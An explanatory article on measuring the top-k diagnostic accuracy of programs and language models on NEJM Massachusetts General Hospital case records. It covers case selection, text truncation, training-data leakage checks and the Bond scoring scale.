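# Testing diagnostic systems on published case records with top-k accuracy

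## The test and the cases it uses

Top-k accuracy on published case records measures how well a computer program diagnoses difficult illnesses. Each record describes one real patient whose final diagnosis doctors established. An evaluator gives the program the opening part of the record and asks for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis. If the final diagnosis is among the first k entries, the case is a hit. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases that are hits.

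Most tests of this kind use cases from a single series, the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has printed for about a century. Each instalment reports a clinicopathological conference (CPC), a teaching session in which an expert reasons from a patient's history to a diagnosis, and the patient's doctors then reveal what the illness turned out to be. Researchers were testing diagnostic programs on these conferences decades before language models existed, and they still do.

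### One conference from start to finish

A published CPC opens with a section headed "Presentation of Case", in which the patient's doctors give the history, examination findings and early test results. In the next section, "Differential Diagnosis", a discussant weighs the candidate diseases and settles on one. The discussant is an expert who typically had no part in the patient's care and works only from the presentation. The CPC then gives the results of later tests, often a biopsy or other pathology, and the final diagnosis.

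The evaluator gives the program only the text that comes before the discussant begins to speak, because the discussant's section names the likely diseases and the later sections give the answer. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 this way on 70 conferences from 2021 and 2022. They pasted each truncated case into a new chat so that nothing could carry over from one patient to the next. In their prompt, they explained how these conferences work and asked for a differential diagnosis ranked by probability. They had settled the wording beforehand on seven other cases from 2023.

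Two of the returned lists illustrate what checking for a hit involves. One was for a patient with encephalitis (brain inflammation) due to Behçet disease, which inflames blood vessels. The other was for a patient with myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) due to the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*.

| Rank | Patient with Behçet encephalitis | Patient with *Listeria* myocarditis |
|---|---|---|
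| 1 | Neuro-Behçet disease | Lyme carditis |
| 2 | Viral meningitis | Giant cell myocarditis |
| 3 | Bacterial meningitis | Viral myocarditis |
| 4 | Tuberculous meningitis | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 5 | Fungal meningitis | Sarcoidosis |
| 6 | Primary central nervous system vasculitis | Chagas disease |
| 7 | Central nervous system lymphoma | Autoimmune myocarditis |
| 8 | Neurosarcoidosis | Drug-induced myocarditis |
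| 9 | Central nervous system lupus | Parvovirus B19 myocarditis |
| 10 | Multiple sclerosis | Toxoplasmosis myocarditis |

The left-hand list is an easy hit because its first entry, "neuro-Behçet disease", is the usual name for the final diagnosis, Behçet disease in the nervous system. Even here, somebody has to know that the two phrases mean the same thing. A program that only compared the text would have recorded a miss.

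The right-hand list is harder to score. GPT-4 identified the correct organ and the correct kind of process, and it listed viral, bacterial and parasitic causes, but no entry mentions *Listeria*. Kanjee and colleagues rated each list on the Bond score, a scale from 0 to 5 for how close a list comes to the final diagnosis, and gave this one a 4, meaning very close but not exact. Top-k accuracy records only hits and misses, so the judge (the person or language model that decides whether entries match) has to decide whether a very close entry is enough. If it isn't, the case is a miss at every k. If it is, the judge must also decide which entry was close, because a hit at rank 2 counts toward top-3 accuracy but a hit at rank 4 does not.

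### The formula

Suppose a test has n cases, and let r_i be the position of the final diagnosis in the list for case i. Then

$$\text{top-}k \text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \le k\,]$$

The bold 1 is an indicator that equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the hits, and dividing by n gives their share of all cases. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the final diagnosis is first on the list, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first ten entries. Because each case has one correct answer, top-k accuracy equals recall at k, which in information retrieval is the fraction of the correct items that a search returns in its first k results.

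A final diagnosis that is missing from the list has no rank, so r_i is usually set to infinity, which makes the indicator 0 for every k. The mean rank depends on how these cases are handled. Kanjee and colleagues reported a mean rank of 2.5 for the final diagnosis, but that average covers only the 45 cases in which GPT-4 listed it and leaves out the other 25. A program could improve a mean calculated this way by dropping the least likely diagnoses from the bottom of its lists, but its top-10 accuracy would fall.

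For example, GPT-4 put the final diagnosis first in 27 of the same 70 cases, a top-1 accuracy of 39%. It included the final diagnosis anywhere in its list in 45 cases, or 64%. This is close to a top-10 accuracy but not strictly one, because the lists varied in length and averaged nine entries. Top-k accuracy can only stay level or rise as k grows, and the difference here comes from the 18 cases in which GPT-4 listed the right disease below a wrong one. The mean rank of the final diagnosis across the 45 cases was 2.5, so in those 18 it ranked just above fifth place on average.

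### From Cabot's conferences to language models

The cases began as a teaching exercise, long before computers. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*, Walter Cannon began teaching medicine from case studies in the late 1800s because he admired the case method that a college roommate had encountered at Harvard Law School. The physician Richard Cabot made the exercise a formal part of teaching in 1900. According to the hospital's Russell Museum (2025), Cabot began publishing the cases in 1915, sending four a week to roughly 800 subscribers at $5 a year. In 1923 they moved into the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*, which became the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1928. (The hospital's history gives 1924 for the move, but the earliest case in the archive that researchers later assembled dates from October 25, 1923.) An expert took questions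 on the patient's history and offered a diagnosis, and the audience then learned what the autopsy had found. At the time, an autopsy was the only way to be certain of the diagnosis.

This format, with a problem, an expert's attempt and an answer known for certain, suited people who wanted to know whether a machine could diagnose. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published a paper in *Science* on the logic and probability behind medical diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit them with proposing complex cases as the standard for judging medical computing systems, and describe the NEJM conferences as the benchmark for every generation of such systems since.

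The best documented of the early attempts is INTERNIST-1, a program for the whole of internal medicine that a group at the University of Pittsburgh built in the 1970s. About 15 person-years of work went into its profiles of more than 500 diseases, which used weights to link each disease to findings from a vocabulary of about 3,550. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested it on conferences from 1969, a year they chose because they had used none of its cases while developing the program. They entered only the findings that the published case gave before the pathology, as evaluators do today.

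Miller and colleagues also excluded every case with a major diagnosis that INTERNIST-1 did not yet have on file, which left 19 of 42. Of the 43 major diagnoses in those 19 cases, INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians 28 and the expert discussants 35. A firm conclusion counted as correct if the pathologists confirmed it, and an unresolved list counted only if the correct disease was at the top. This is in effect a test at k = 1, except that Miller and colleagues counted diagnoses, while later evaluators count cases.

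The INTERNIST-1 trial excluded diseases the program had no profile for. This was fair, since the program could not have named them, but it means the score of 25 out of 43 applies only to diseases the program covered. The program would have done worse on arbitrary patients. A person also had to translate each case into the program's vocabulary by hand, reducing months of illness to one undated list of findings, and so did part of the work of interpreting the case.

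Commercial and hospital programs called diagnosis generators followed. They turn a set of clinical findings into a ranked list of diagnoses. DXplain, one of the longest-lived, came from the same hospital as the cases. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* dates its first version to 1984. The Bond score comes from a 2012 comparison of these generators, and researchers were still running two of them on NEJM conferences in 2022.

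With language models, evaluators can skip the translation step and paste in the prose as printed, which is probably a large part of why the tests have grown. Miller and colleagues used 19 cases, Kanjee and colleagues 70, and Brodeur and colleagues 143. McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, started from 326. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest set so far in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*. They collected all 7,102 conferences published up to February 2025 and used 377 recent ones for the differential diagnosis test in their benchmark, CPC-Bench.

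### Why evaluators keep using them

Miller and colleagues chose the conferences because they are hard and because the write-ups contain enough detail for a computer to analyse, and both reasons still hold. Difficulty is useful because a test that every system passes cannot be used to compare them. On the 1969 cases, even the discussants missed 8 of the 43 diagnoses. Caruso's *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* quotes Arjun Manrai, who leads the Harvard group behind CPC-Bench, as saying that the cases are "filled with distractions and red herrings".

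The patients are also real, and the correct diagnosis does not depend on a panel's opinion. McDuff and colleagues describe the typical case as ending in a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The evaluator offers no answer options on a CPC, so a model has to name the disease from the whole of medicine rather than pick it from perhaps five, as it would on a multiple-choice licensing examination. Finally, each case includes a human's attempt to diagnose the patient from the same information.

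A high score is meant to show that a program can name the right disease from what the doctors knew before the decisive test. This is part of diagnosis, since a doctor who has not thought of a disease will seldom order the test that would prove it. But it is a limited part, because by the time the evaluator cuts off the record, someone has already examined the patient, chosen the early tests and organized the findings for physicians to read.

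Researchers who test diagnostic systems on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) have warned about the limits of these cases from the beginning, and their advice has changed little in forty years. Miller and colleagues wrote that their evaluation was never intended to validate INTERNIST-1 for clinical use and that CPCs "should not be used for such a purpose". Kanjee and colleagues call the conferences diagnostic puzzles, and Buckley and colleagues warn that careless use of them can overstate how well a system would perform with actual patients.

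### Where the test stands in 2026

Buckley and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, ranked the final diagnosis first in 60% of their 377 cases and in the top ten in 84%. Brodeur and colleagues think programs have met the challenge that Ledley and Lusted set, and they want prospective clinical trials next.

On October 8, 2025, the journal itself published a case with a program as one of two discussants. Case 28-2025 concerned a 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever and low blood oxygen. Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a San Francisco physician with a reputation as a master diagnostician, wrote one differential diagnosis. Dr. CaBot, a system that Manrai's group built on o3 and named after Richard Cabot, generated the other. According to NEJM Clinician, the journal's digest for practising doctors, both had the same presentation and initial imaging, and neither could see the other's reasoning.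 The editors printed the program's text verbatim, including its errors, with a note that nobody had checked it for correctness. Caruso reports that the program reached a final diagnosis comparable to Dhaliwal's by a different route.

As evidence of accuracy, this one case counts as a single 1 or 0 in the formula above. CaBot also has more to work with than a model answering a bare prompt. Before writing, it can search an index of medical abstracts up to 25 times, and it receives the published discussions of two similar past conferences as models of style. NEJM Clinician describes it as trained on all the published case records, but Buckley and colleagues describe it as looking up past cases, and they exclude the case under test from the search. CaBot writes an essay like a discussant's, so to score it on CPC-Bench, they first had another language model extract up to ten diagnoses from the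 text.

The series continues, so evaluators can test models on cases published after the models were trained, which cannot have been in their training data. *Case 20-2026* (Ahonkhai, Heller and Schrader, 2026), for example, discusses a 38-year-old man with abdominal pain.

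## Choosing the cases and the text the system sees

Before running a diagnostic system on the conferences, an evaluator has to decide which cases to include and where to cut off the text of each one. Either choice can change the score by more than the difference between two competing systems. The evaluator also has to find out whether the system's training data included the cases and their answers.

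### Which conferences count

In some conferences, the illness is clear early on and the discussion concerns treatment, so a system could score a hit by copying the diagnosis from the presentation. Evaluators try to remove these cases. Kanjee and colleagues kept 70 of the 80 conferences from 2021 and 2022. McDuff and colleagues dropped 23 of 326 because they dealt mainly with managing the patient. Buckley and colleagues used a rule that needs no medical judgement. They kept only conferences with a section headed "Differential Diagnosis", which left 377 of the 409 that the journal published between January 2015 and February 2025. Brodeur and colleagues chose their 143 cases in the same way.

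These rules probably make the test a little harder, since many of the cases they remove would have been easy hits. Studies that use them can still end up with different sets of cases. McDuff and colleagues count 75 conferences from 2021 and 2022, five more than Kanjee and colleagues used from the same two years. If the GPT-4 test had included those five, its score of 64% could have been anywhere from 60% to 67%, depending on how many GPT-4 got right.

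Removing unsolvable cases has the opposite effect, and a larger one. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how a doctor's suggestions influence language models. From 78 conferences published between January 2024 and January 2026, a clinician excluded 17, most of them because nobody could reach the diagnosis from the presentation alone, for example because it depended on a laboratory result that the journal disclosed later. Some were excluded because the patient died during the presentation, which did not suit the experiment. On the remaining 61 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium and high reasoning settings, listed the final diagnosis 82.5% of the time. If it had missed all 17 excluded cases, its score on the full 78 would have been about 65%. The true score on all 78 is presumably between the two, because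 a model can sometimes guess a disease that the text does not establish.

Removing cases that a clinician thinks the system couldn't diagnose is defensible, much as it was fair not to test INTERNIST-1 on diseases it had no profile for. But the score then measures how often the system names the disease in cases the clinician considers solvable, rather than in all cases. The clinician usually makes this judgment after reading the answer, which makes the clues look stronger.

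Buckley and colleagues used even stricter rules when they compared their program, CaBot, with the published discussants. They excluded conferences in which the discussant already knew the final diagnosis, had helped care for the patient, presented their own figures or tables, or used information missing from the presentation. Discussants therefore do not always work under the same conditions as the program.

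The mix of specialties can also affect the score. McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnostic reasoning, and found a top-10 accuracy of 61.6% on 159 internal medicine cases and 45.5% on 33 paediatric ones. The gap is uncertain because there were so few paediatric cases, but a set with a larger share of them would probably have given AMIE a lower overall score.

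### How the case set can reverse a ranking

Changing the set of cases can change the ranking of diagnostic systems as well as their scores, as Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*. They ran two diagnosis generators on three sets of real cases. Isabel is a commercial product, and Memem7 is a non-commercial program that two of the researchers had built around a network of about 560,000 medical concepts.

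The first set came from a telemedicine platform on which doctors in Mazar-i-Sharif, Afghanistan, sent tissue findings to pathologists abroad. The second came from Coliquio, a German-language forum where physicians discuss patients who puzzle them. The third contained 50 case reports from the NEJM. Many of the Afghan and Coliquio cases had no agreed diagnosis, so Fritz and colleagues scored only the ones that had one.

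| Case set | Cases with a target diagnosis | Memem7 found it | Isabel found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan telemedicine | 74 | 40 (54.1%) | 22 (29.7%) |
| Coliquio forum | 46 | 15 (32.6%) | 34 (73.9%) |
| NEJM case reports | 50 | 28 (56%) | 34 (68%) |
| All three | 170 | 83 (49%) | 90 (53%) |

Memem7 won clearly on the Afghan cases and lost by an even wider margin on the Coliquio cases. On the NEJM cases the difference was not statistically significant, so an evaluator who used only those would have called the two programs roughly equal. The pooled row gives the same impression, and it is misleading, because it averages two large differences that point in opposite directions. (Fritz and colleagues print a p-value of 0.021 for the Coliquio comparison. The counts in the table give one below 0.001.)

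The Afghan cases are very different from those in a CPC. One example in Fritz and colleagues' paper consists of four terms: male, aged 21, liver cyst, fibrosed cyst wall. The target diagnosis is a liver cyst of unknown cause, which nearly restates the input. Memem7's first suggestion was a type of liver cyst. Isabel's was a bile duct cyst, but its later suggestions included intracranial haematoma, multiple sclerosis and fibromyalgia. A program that does badly on such fragments may still do well on a long clinical history.

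Some of the reversal may come from how Fritz and colleagues ran the test. They counted only Isabel's first ten suggestions, whereas Memem7's lists had no length limit and they mention no cutoff for it. One of Memem7's two developers was also among the experts who supplied the target diagnoses for the Afghan cases, where Memem7 did best. Both problems would have favoured Memem7, so neither can explain Isabel's large win on the Coliquio cases. The type of case therefore probably does change which program does better, although the size of the effect is hard to determine from this study.

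Nearly every result in the field calls for caution, because most evaluators use the same Boston series of clinicopathological conferences. These are long, difficult, well-documented hospital cases, and a ranking of systems on them may not hold for a family doctor's patients or for a clinic with few laboratory tests.

### Where to stop the text

Evaluators agree that the text should stop before the discussant begins, but they differ on how much of the earlier text to include. McDuff and colleagues gave AMIE only the history of the present illness, extracted by hand, with a median length of 1,031 words. Buckley and colleagues used the whole "Presentation of Case" section. Longer presentations contain more test results, which bring the reader closer to the diagnosis.

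Buckley and colleagues measured how much this matters as part of CPC-Bench, their set of ten tasks built from the conferences. Ten physicians annotated 20 cases each, with two physicians per case. They divided each presentation into events, which are stretches of text that describe the patient at one time and place, such as at home in the three months before admission. They also marked which test results were abnormal and which the text explicitly called normal. Buckley and colleagues used these annotations to develop and check an automatic annotator based on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and then ran it on all the cases.

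In the stepwise test, a model received the first event and gave a differential diagnosis, then received the next event and gave another, for up to five rounds. After one event, o3 listed the final diagnosis in 27% of the 377 cases. By the fifth event, this had risen 28 points to about 55%, and with the whole presentation it reached 84%. The average case has 8.1 events, and the last gain of nearly 30 points seems to come from those after the fifth, which probably tend to include the examination and test results from the final admission.

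The stopping point also affects comparisons between models. After the first event, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o listed the final diagnosis in 24% of cases, almost level with o3. By the fifth, GPT-4o had gained only 15 points and o3 had gained 29, according to the first version of the paper, which left a gap of about 16 points. A short extract may therefore hide a real difference in how well systems use evidence.

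Rank changed much less than inclusion. In the first version of the paper, o3's mean rank for the correct diagnosis improved by only 0.25 positions between the first event and the last. The extra information may still have helped with ranking, because each new event probably adds harder cases to the average, in which the correct diagnosis is low on the list.

### Hints, images and tables

The people who write up a case already know the diagnosis when they choose which findings to mention. McDuff and colleagues note that the write-up should contain enough clues for a specialist to work out the diagnosis.

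Normal findings are one source of clues. A sentence such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" (no swollen lymph nodes) shows that somebody thought it worth checking, and a patient would never volunteer it. Buckley and colleagues tested how much models rely on these statements by deleting every finding that their annotator had marked as explicitly normal. Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points in the latest version of their paper, and by 4 to 5 in the first. Both drops are small next to o3's top-1 accuracy of 60%, so most of the score does not depend on the normal findings. But the abnormal findings stayed in, and the case writers selected those as well.

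Lopez and colleagues edited their cases more closely than most. They ended each case before a clinician's first explicit reasoning, even if that came partway through the presentation, and removed the authors' names. A name can be a hint, since a model may associate a particular discussant with infectious disease. They kept medications, laboratory values and descriptions of scans. Some of these are also hints, because prescribed drugs suggest what the patient's doctors suspected, but a doctor taking over the patient's care would know them too.

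Most evaluators leave out figures and tables, but 356 of the 377 cases in CPC-Bench have at least one. The main CPC-Bench test uses text only. AMIE also saw only text, although the physicians in that study had the images and tables. To test how much the figures and tables reveal on their own, Buckley and colleagues gave models the images and tables from the 356 cases without the narrative. o3 ranked the final diagnosis first in 19% of cases and in the top ten in 40%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 13% and 40%.

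So the figures alone carry a good deal of diagnostic information. This experiment can't show how much they would add to the text, because the 40% may be mostly cases that o3 already solves from the narrative.

A test without the images is also easier than it sounds. The written presentation often describes what a scan showed, so the system receives a radiologist's interpretation and doesn't have to read the scan itself. Models are much weaker at reading scans. Using another NEJM series, the Image Challenge, Buckley and colleagues found that o3 chose the right diagnosis from five options for 55% of the radiology images given without a patient history. A text-only score of 84% therefore partly reflects work that human experts did for the model.

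### Whether the system has already read the case

Language models learn from large collections of text, which are likely to include cases from a famous medical journal and commentary that gives the answers. Leakage occurs when a test case and its answer are in the training data. A model that has memorized a case can score a hit without any diagnostic ability, and its list will look the same as one produced by reasoning.

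The usual check for memorization is to compare the model's scores on cases published before and after its stated training cutoff. Developers collect no text for the model's main round of training (pretraining) after that date, so the text can't include cases published later. A much better score on the older cases suggests memorization.

Brodeur and colleagues compared the performance of OpenAI's o1-preview on cases published before and after its October 2023 training cutoff. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. They reported no evidence of a significant difference (p = 0.59).

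That result is much weaker than it sounds. They do not print the number of cases on each side, but it is possible to work it out. The overall score was 112 of 143, and the only counts that fit this total and both percentages are 87 of 109 before the cutoff and 25 of 34 after it. (A standard chi-squared test on these counts also reproduces the p-value of 0.59.) The difference is

$$\frac{87}{109} - \frac{25}{34} = 0.798 - 0.735 \approx 0.06$$

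and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +23 percentage points. The data are compatible with no memorization at all, and also with memorization that adds 20 points to the score on older cases. With only 34 newer cases, the check would need a true difference of about 25 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A high p-value here mostly reflects the small sample.

Even with more cases, the newer ones may be harder or easier than the older ones, which could create a difference in accuracy without leakage or hide one caused by leakage. The stated cutoff date may also be too early, since developers continue training models after pretraining and may use more recent text.

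CPC-Bench has the same shortage of new cases. Buckley and colleagues checked all their models on cases from before and after each model's training cutoff, but o3's pretraining data stops at the end of May 2024 and their 377 cases end in February 2025. Only nine of the 122 months the set covers come after o3's cutoff, so probably about 30 cases do.

### Two better checks

Developers can search their own training data instead of relying on dates. McDuff and colleagues, at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, separated out the cases whose text did not overlap with AMIE's pretraining data. AMIE's top-10 accuracy was lower on this subset than on the full set (55.4% against 59.1%), but its top-1 accuracy was higher (35.4% against 29.2%).

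Physicians also worked on the same cases, which gives a measure of difficulty that a split by date lacks. Without assistance, they listed the final diagnosis for 34.6% of the no-overlap cases and 33.6% of the full set, so the two groups seem about equally hard for people. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of leakage on AMIE, but it can't exclude a moderate one, because the subset is small and top-10 accuracy on it has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

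The size of the subset is uncertain. McDuff and colleagues give it as 56 cases, but their top-1 accuracy of 35.4% is impossible with 56 cases (19 hits would be 33.9% and 20 would be 35.7%). All their percentages for the subset fit 65 cases, with 23 hits at top-1 and 36 at top-10. The misprint makes little difference to the conclusion.

Lopez and colleagues controlled for difficulty in another way, apparently without intending to. They ran each model 20 times on each of their 61 cases and compared its results on cases from before and after its cutoff. They could do this for 17 versions of five models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a version. On average, the versions did 0.83 points better on the newer cases, whereas leakage would make them do better on the older ones. They concluded that no model had a significant advantage on the older cases.

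In their supplementary table, two of the four versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 do significantly worse on newer cases, which contradicts this. The results can be compared directly with those for Google's Gemini 3 models. Both companies give January 2025 as the cutoff, so the same 31 cases fall before it and the same 30 after it.

| Model version | Older cases (31) | Newer cases (30) | Change in points |
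|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 74.8% | 66.0% | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, largest thinking budget | 75.2% | 67.5% | −7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 76.0% | 80.2% | +4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 76.3% | 81.7% | +5.4 |

The newer cases were, if anything, easier for the Gemini models, so greater difficulty doesn't readily explain why Sonnet 4.5 did worse on them. Lopez and colleagues also tested each model with a doctor's list from which the correct diagnosis had been removed. In that condition, all four versions of Sonnet 4.5 scored 14 to 17 points lower on the newer cases than on the older ones, while the Gemini models' scores differed by about 3 points at most. Lopez and colleagues note that a model that had already seen a case might keep the right diagnosis despite misleading advice, and this pattern fits that explanation.

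The evidence is still only suggestive. The p-values in the table (0.008 and 0.016 after correction for multiple tests) are about what a test would give if it treated all 1,220 runs as separate patients. The 20 runs on each case tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is closer to 61. Sonnet 4.5 may also just be weaker on the diseases in the newer group. But the average across 17 versions is not a good test for leakage, because leakage is specific to each model. The average can hide one model that has seen the cases among several that have not.

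### Newer cases and unpublished cases

The simplest remedy is to test only on cases published after the model's cutoff, but there are few of them. Lopez and colleagues found 78 conferences in about two years and could use 61, or roughly 30 a year. A system that gets 24 of 30 cases right scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%. Newer models also have later cutoffs, which leaves fewer cases to test on. Only 20 of the 61 were new for Claude Opus 4.5, whose cutoff was May 2025.

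A cutoff also offers no protection if the system can search the web, because it can look up the published answer. Keeping a benchmark private does not help much either. Buckley and colleagues hold back the full CPC-Bench set for a leaderboard, but the journal has already published every case in it.

Unpublished cases avoid the problem of memorization. Researchers compared DXplain with language models on 36 such cases. Brodeur and colleagues used six short cases whose owners have kept them private since the 1990s so that programs could not memorize them. o1-preview earned a median of 97% of the available points, and GPT-4 had earlier earned 92%. Six cases this easy for current models can hardly distinguish between those models. Lopez and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on six unreleased cases from a clinical trial, and in five of them it listed the correct diagnosis on every run.

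Hospital records are a larger source. Brodeur and colleagues took 79 patients from two weeks of emergency admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and gave the models unedited text from the electronic record at triage, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to the ward or intensive care. These cases had not appeared in a journal, so the models could not have encountered them there. But the answers are less certain than in a CPC. Two physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis, so the correct answer depends more on judgement than a biopsy result does.

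The latest version of the paper by Buckley and colleagues has a harder set, drawn from 84 letters that doctors had written about patients for the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illness nobody has been able to diagnose. They dropped 12 letters that were too short or had no diagnosis to compare against. The network had evaluated and diagnosed only 26 of the remaining 72 patients. For the other 46, the reference answer was a less certain diagnosis that the network had suggested from the medical records. CaBot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, named the specific disease or gene for 46 of the 72 patients (64%), and for 13 of the 26 whom the network had evaluated and diagnosed.

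## Deciding whether a listed diagnosis counts as correct

CaBot scored 64% on the letters from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network when an answer had to name the specific disease or gene, and would have scored 69% (50 of 72 patients) if the right category of disease had been enough. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the CPC-Bench paper, reports both figures. A genetic counsellor compared each answer with the network's diagnosis and discussed doubtful cases with a colleague. Every top-k score depends on many such judgements, and a more lenient evaluator gets a higher score from the same lists.

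### Why disease names are hard to compare

Many diseases have more than one name. GPT-4 and o1-preview both considered eosinophilic granulomatosis with polyangiitis for one conference patient, but o1-preview gave the disease's older name, Churg-Strauss syndrome, first. A loose text comparison could also easily match different diseases with similar names, such as erysipelas and erysipeloid, which are skin infections caused by different bacteria.

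Diagnoses also differ in how specific they are. The final diagnosis in one conference was anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis, a form of inflammatory skin and muscle disease that doctors recognize by a particular antibody. If a system had listed only "dermatomyositis", one judge might count that as correct and another might object that it leaves out the part that was hard to find. McDuff and colleagues, in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, think such disagreements are the likely reason their results differ from those of Kanjee and colleagues on the same cases. A sample list they print for AMIE begins with Sézary syndrome and has "cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, not otherwise specified" eighth. Sézary syndrome is one type of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, so a judge who accepts umbrella terms would count the list as correct for any disease in that family.

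For an infection, a system may name the right organ but the wrong organism, as GPT-4 did for the patient with *Listeria* myocarditis. The list then points the doctor to the right organ, but the doctor still needs to know the organism to choose a treatment.

Some patients have two final diagnoses, or one diagnosis with two parts. The top-k formula allows one rank per case, so the evaluator has to decide whether one correct part is enough. The INTERNIST-1 trial avoided the problem by counting diagnoses instead of patients. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency patients, scored answers from 0 to 2. A system earned 2 points only if it gave all the major diagnoses, and 1 point if it got one of several right or if its error was too small to change the treatment. In a conference about Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, o1-preview's first entry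 named only the lung disease, although its introductory line mentioned involvement outside the lungs. Brodeur and colleagues gave the list full marks.

Even finding the correct answer in the published text requires a rule. Buckley and colleagues use the last section of each conference that contains the term "diagnosis". This rule is easy to reproduce, but the judge must still interpret the section, which may contain a phrase combining an organ, a disease process and an organism.

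### The Bond score, level by level

Evaluators who want more than a yes or no usually use the Bond score. Bond, Schwartz, Weaver and colleagues introduced it in *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (2012), where they tested four programs on 20 cases from the NEJM and a self-assessment course for physicians. Isabel and DXplain both averaged 3.45, Diagnosis Pro 2.65 and PEPID 1.70.

The table gives the levels as Kanjee and colleagues used them, with GPT-4's list for one patient at each level.

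| Score | What the list contains | Final diagnosis | What GPT-4 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease, then nine other conditions |
| 4 | Something very close | Myocarditis due to *Listeria* | Lyme carditis, giant cell myocarditis, viral myocarditis and seven others |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae* | Cellulitis (a skin infection) from *Streptococcus*, *Staphylococcus*, *Pasteurella* or *Capnocytophaga*; gas gangrene; *Vibrio* cellulitis; compartment syndrome; erysipelas; Lyme-associated cellulitis |
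| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Inflammation related to cerebral amyloid angiopathy (protein deposits in the brain's blood vessels) | Autoimmune encephalitis; vasculitis, lymphoma or sarcoidosis of the brain; encephalitis from cancer or infection; Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease; two others |
| 0 | Nothing close | Anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis | Valley fever, lupus, widespread histoplasmosis, Behçet disease, mixed connective tissue disease and five others |

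In both the *Listeria* and the *Erysipelothrix* cases, GPT-4 listed the right kind of infection or inflammation in the right place but missed the organism, yet one list scored a 4 and the other a 3. The wording of the scale does not explain the difference.

The score also does not depend on rank. For the *Erysipelothrix* patient, o1-preview put anthrax first, tularemia second and the correct infection third, and its list still scored 5. An evaluator who wants top-1 or top-3 accuracy therefore has to record the position of the match separately.

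The lowest Bond score varies between studies. Kanjee and colleagues use 0 as the lowest score and skip 1, while McDuff and colleagues give 1 to a list with nothing related in it. The abstract of the 2012 paper describes a scale from one to five, but its results imply that some lists scored 0. The 95% confidence interval for PEPID, 0.71 to 2.69, is too wide for 20 scores that average 1.70 and never fall below 1. Average Bond scores from different studies are therefore not always on the same scale, but this doesn't affect the share of lists that scored 5.

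An average also hides the number of hits. According to the blog Real Psychiatry, the two programs that tied at 3.45 found the exact diagnosis in 9 and 10 of the 20 cases. (The blog prints the scale upside down, so its details need some caution.)

### What the threshold does to the result

Top-k accuracy requires a cutoff somewhere on this scale. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, April 2026), the *Science* version of the o1-preview study, uses three different cutoffs for the conference cases alone.

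| System and cases | Exact diagnosis (5) | Exact or very close (4–5) | Closely related also counts (3–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 70 cases | 45 (64%) | 51 (72.9%) | not reported |
| o1-preview, same 70 cases | not reported | 62 (88.6%) | not reported |
| o1-preview, 143 cases | 112 (78.3%) | not reported | 140 (97.9%) |

Counting very close diagnoses as well as exact ones adds 6 cases to GPT-4's total, or about 9 percentage points. The loosest cutoff adds 28 cases to o1-preview's total, or nearly 20 points.

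Brodeur and colleagues describe the 97.9% as the accuracy when "potentially helpful or very close diagnoses" count too, which correspond to levels 3 and 4. The epocrates synopsis for clinicians, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), calls them "near-miss diagnoses", which could be misread as level 4 alone. By the 97.9% standard, GPT-4's list for the *Erysipelothrix* patient would count as correct, although none of its nine entries is the patient's disease. The lower quartile of GPT-4's scores was 3, so at least three-quarters of its lists would also pass.

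A threshold this loose leaves little room to tell good systems apart, since o1-preview failed on only three cases. It also counts lists that "might have helped" a doctor, whereas top-k accuracy measures whether the list contains the diagnosis. Counting only exact diagnoses therefore gives the better main result, with levels 4 and 5 combined as a second figure for readers who would also accept a very close diagnosis.

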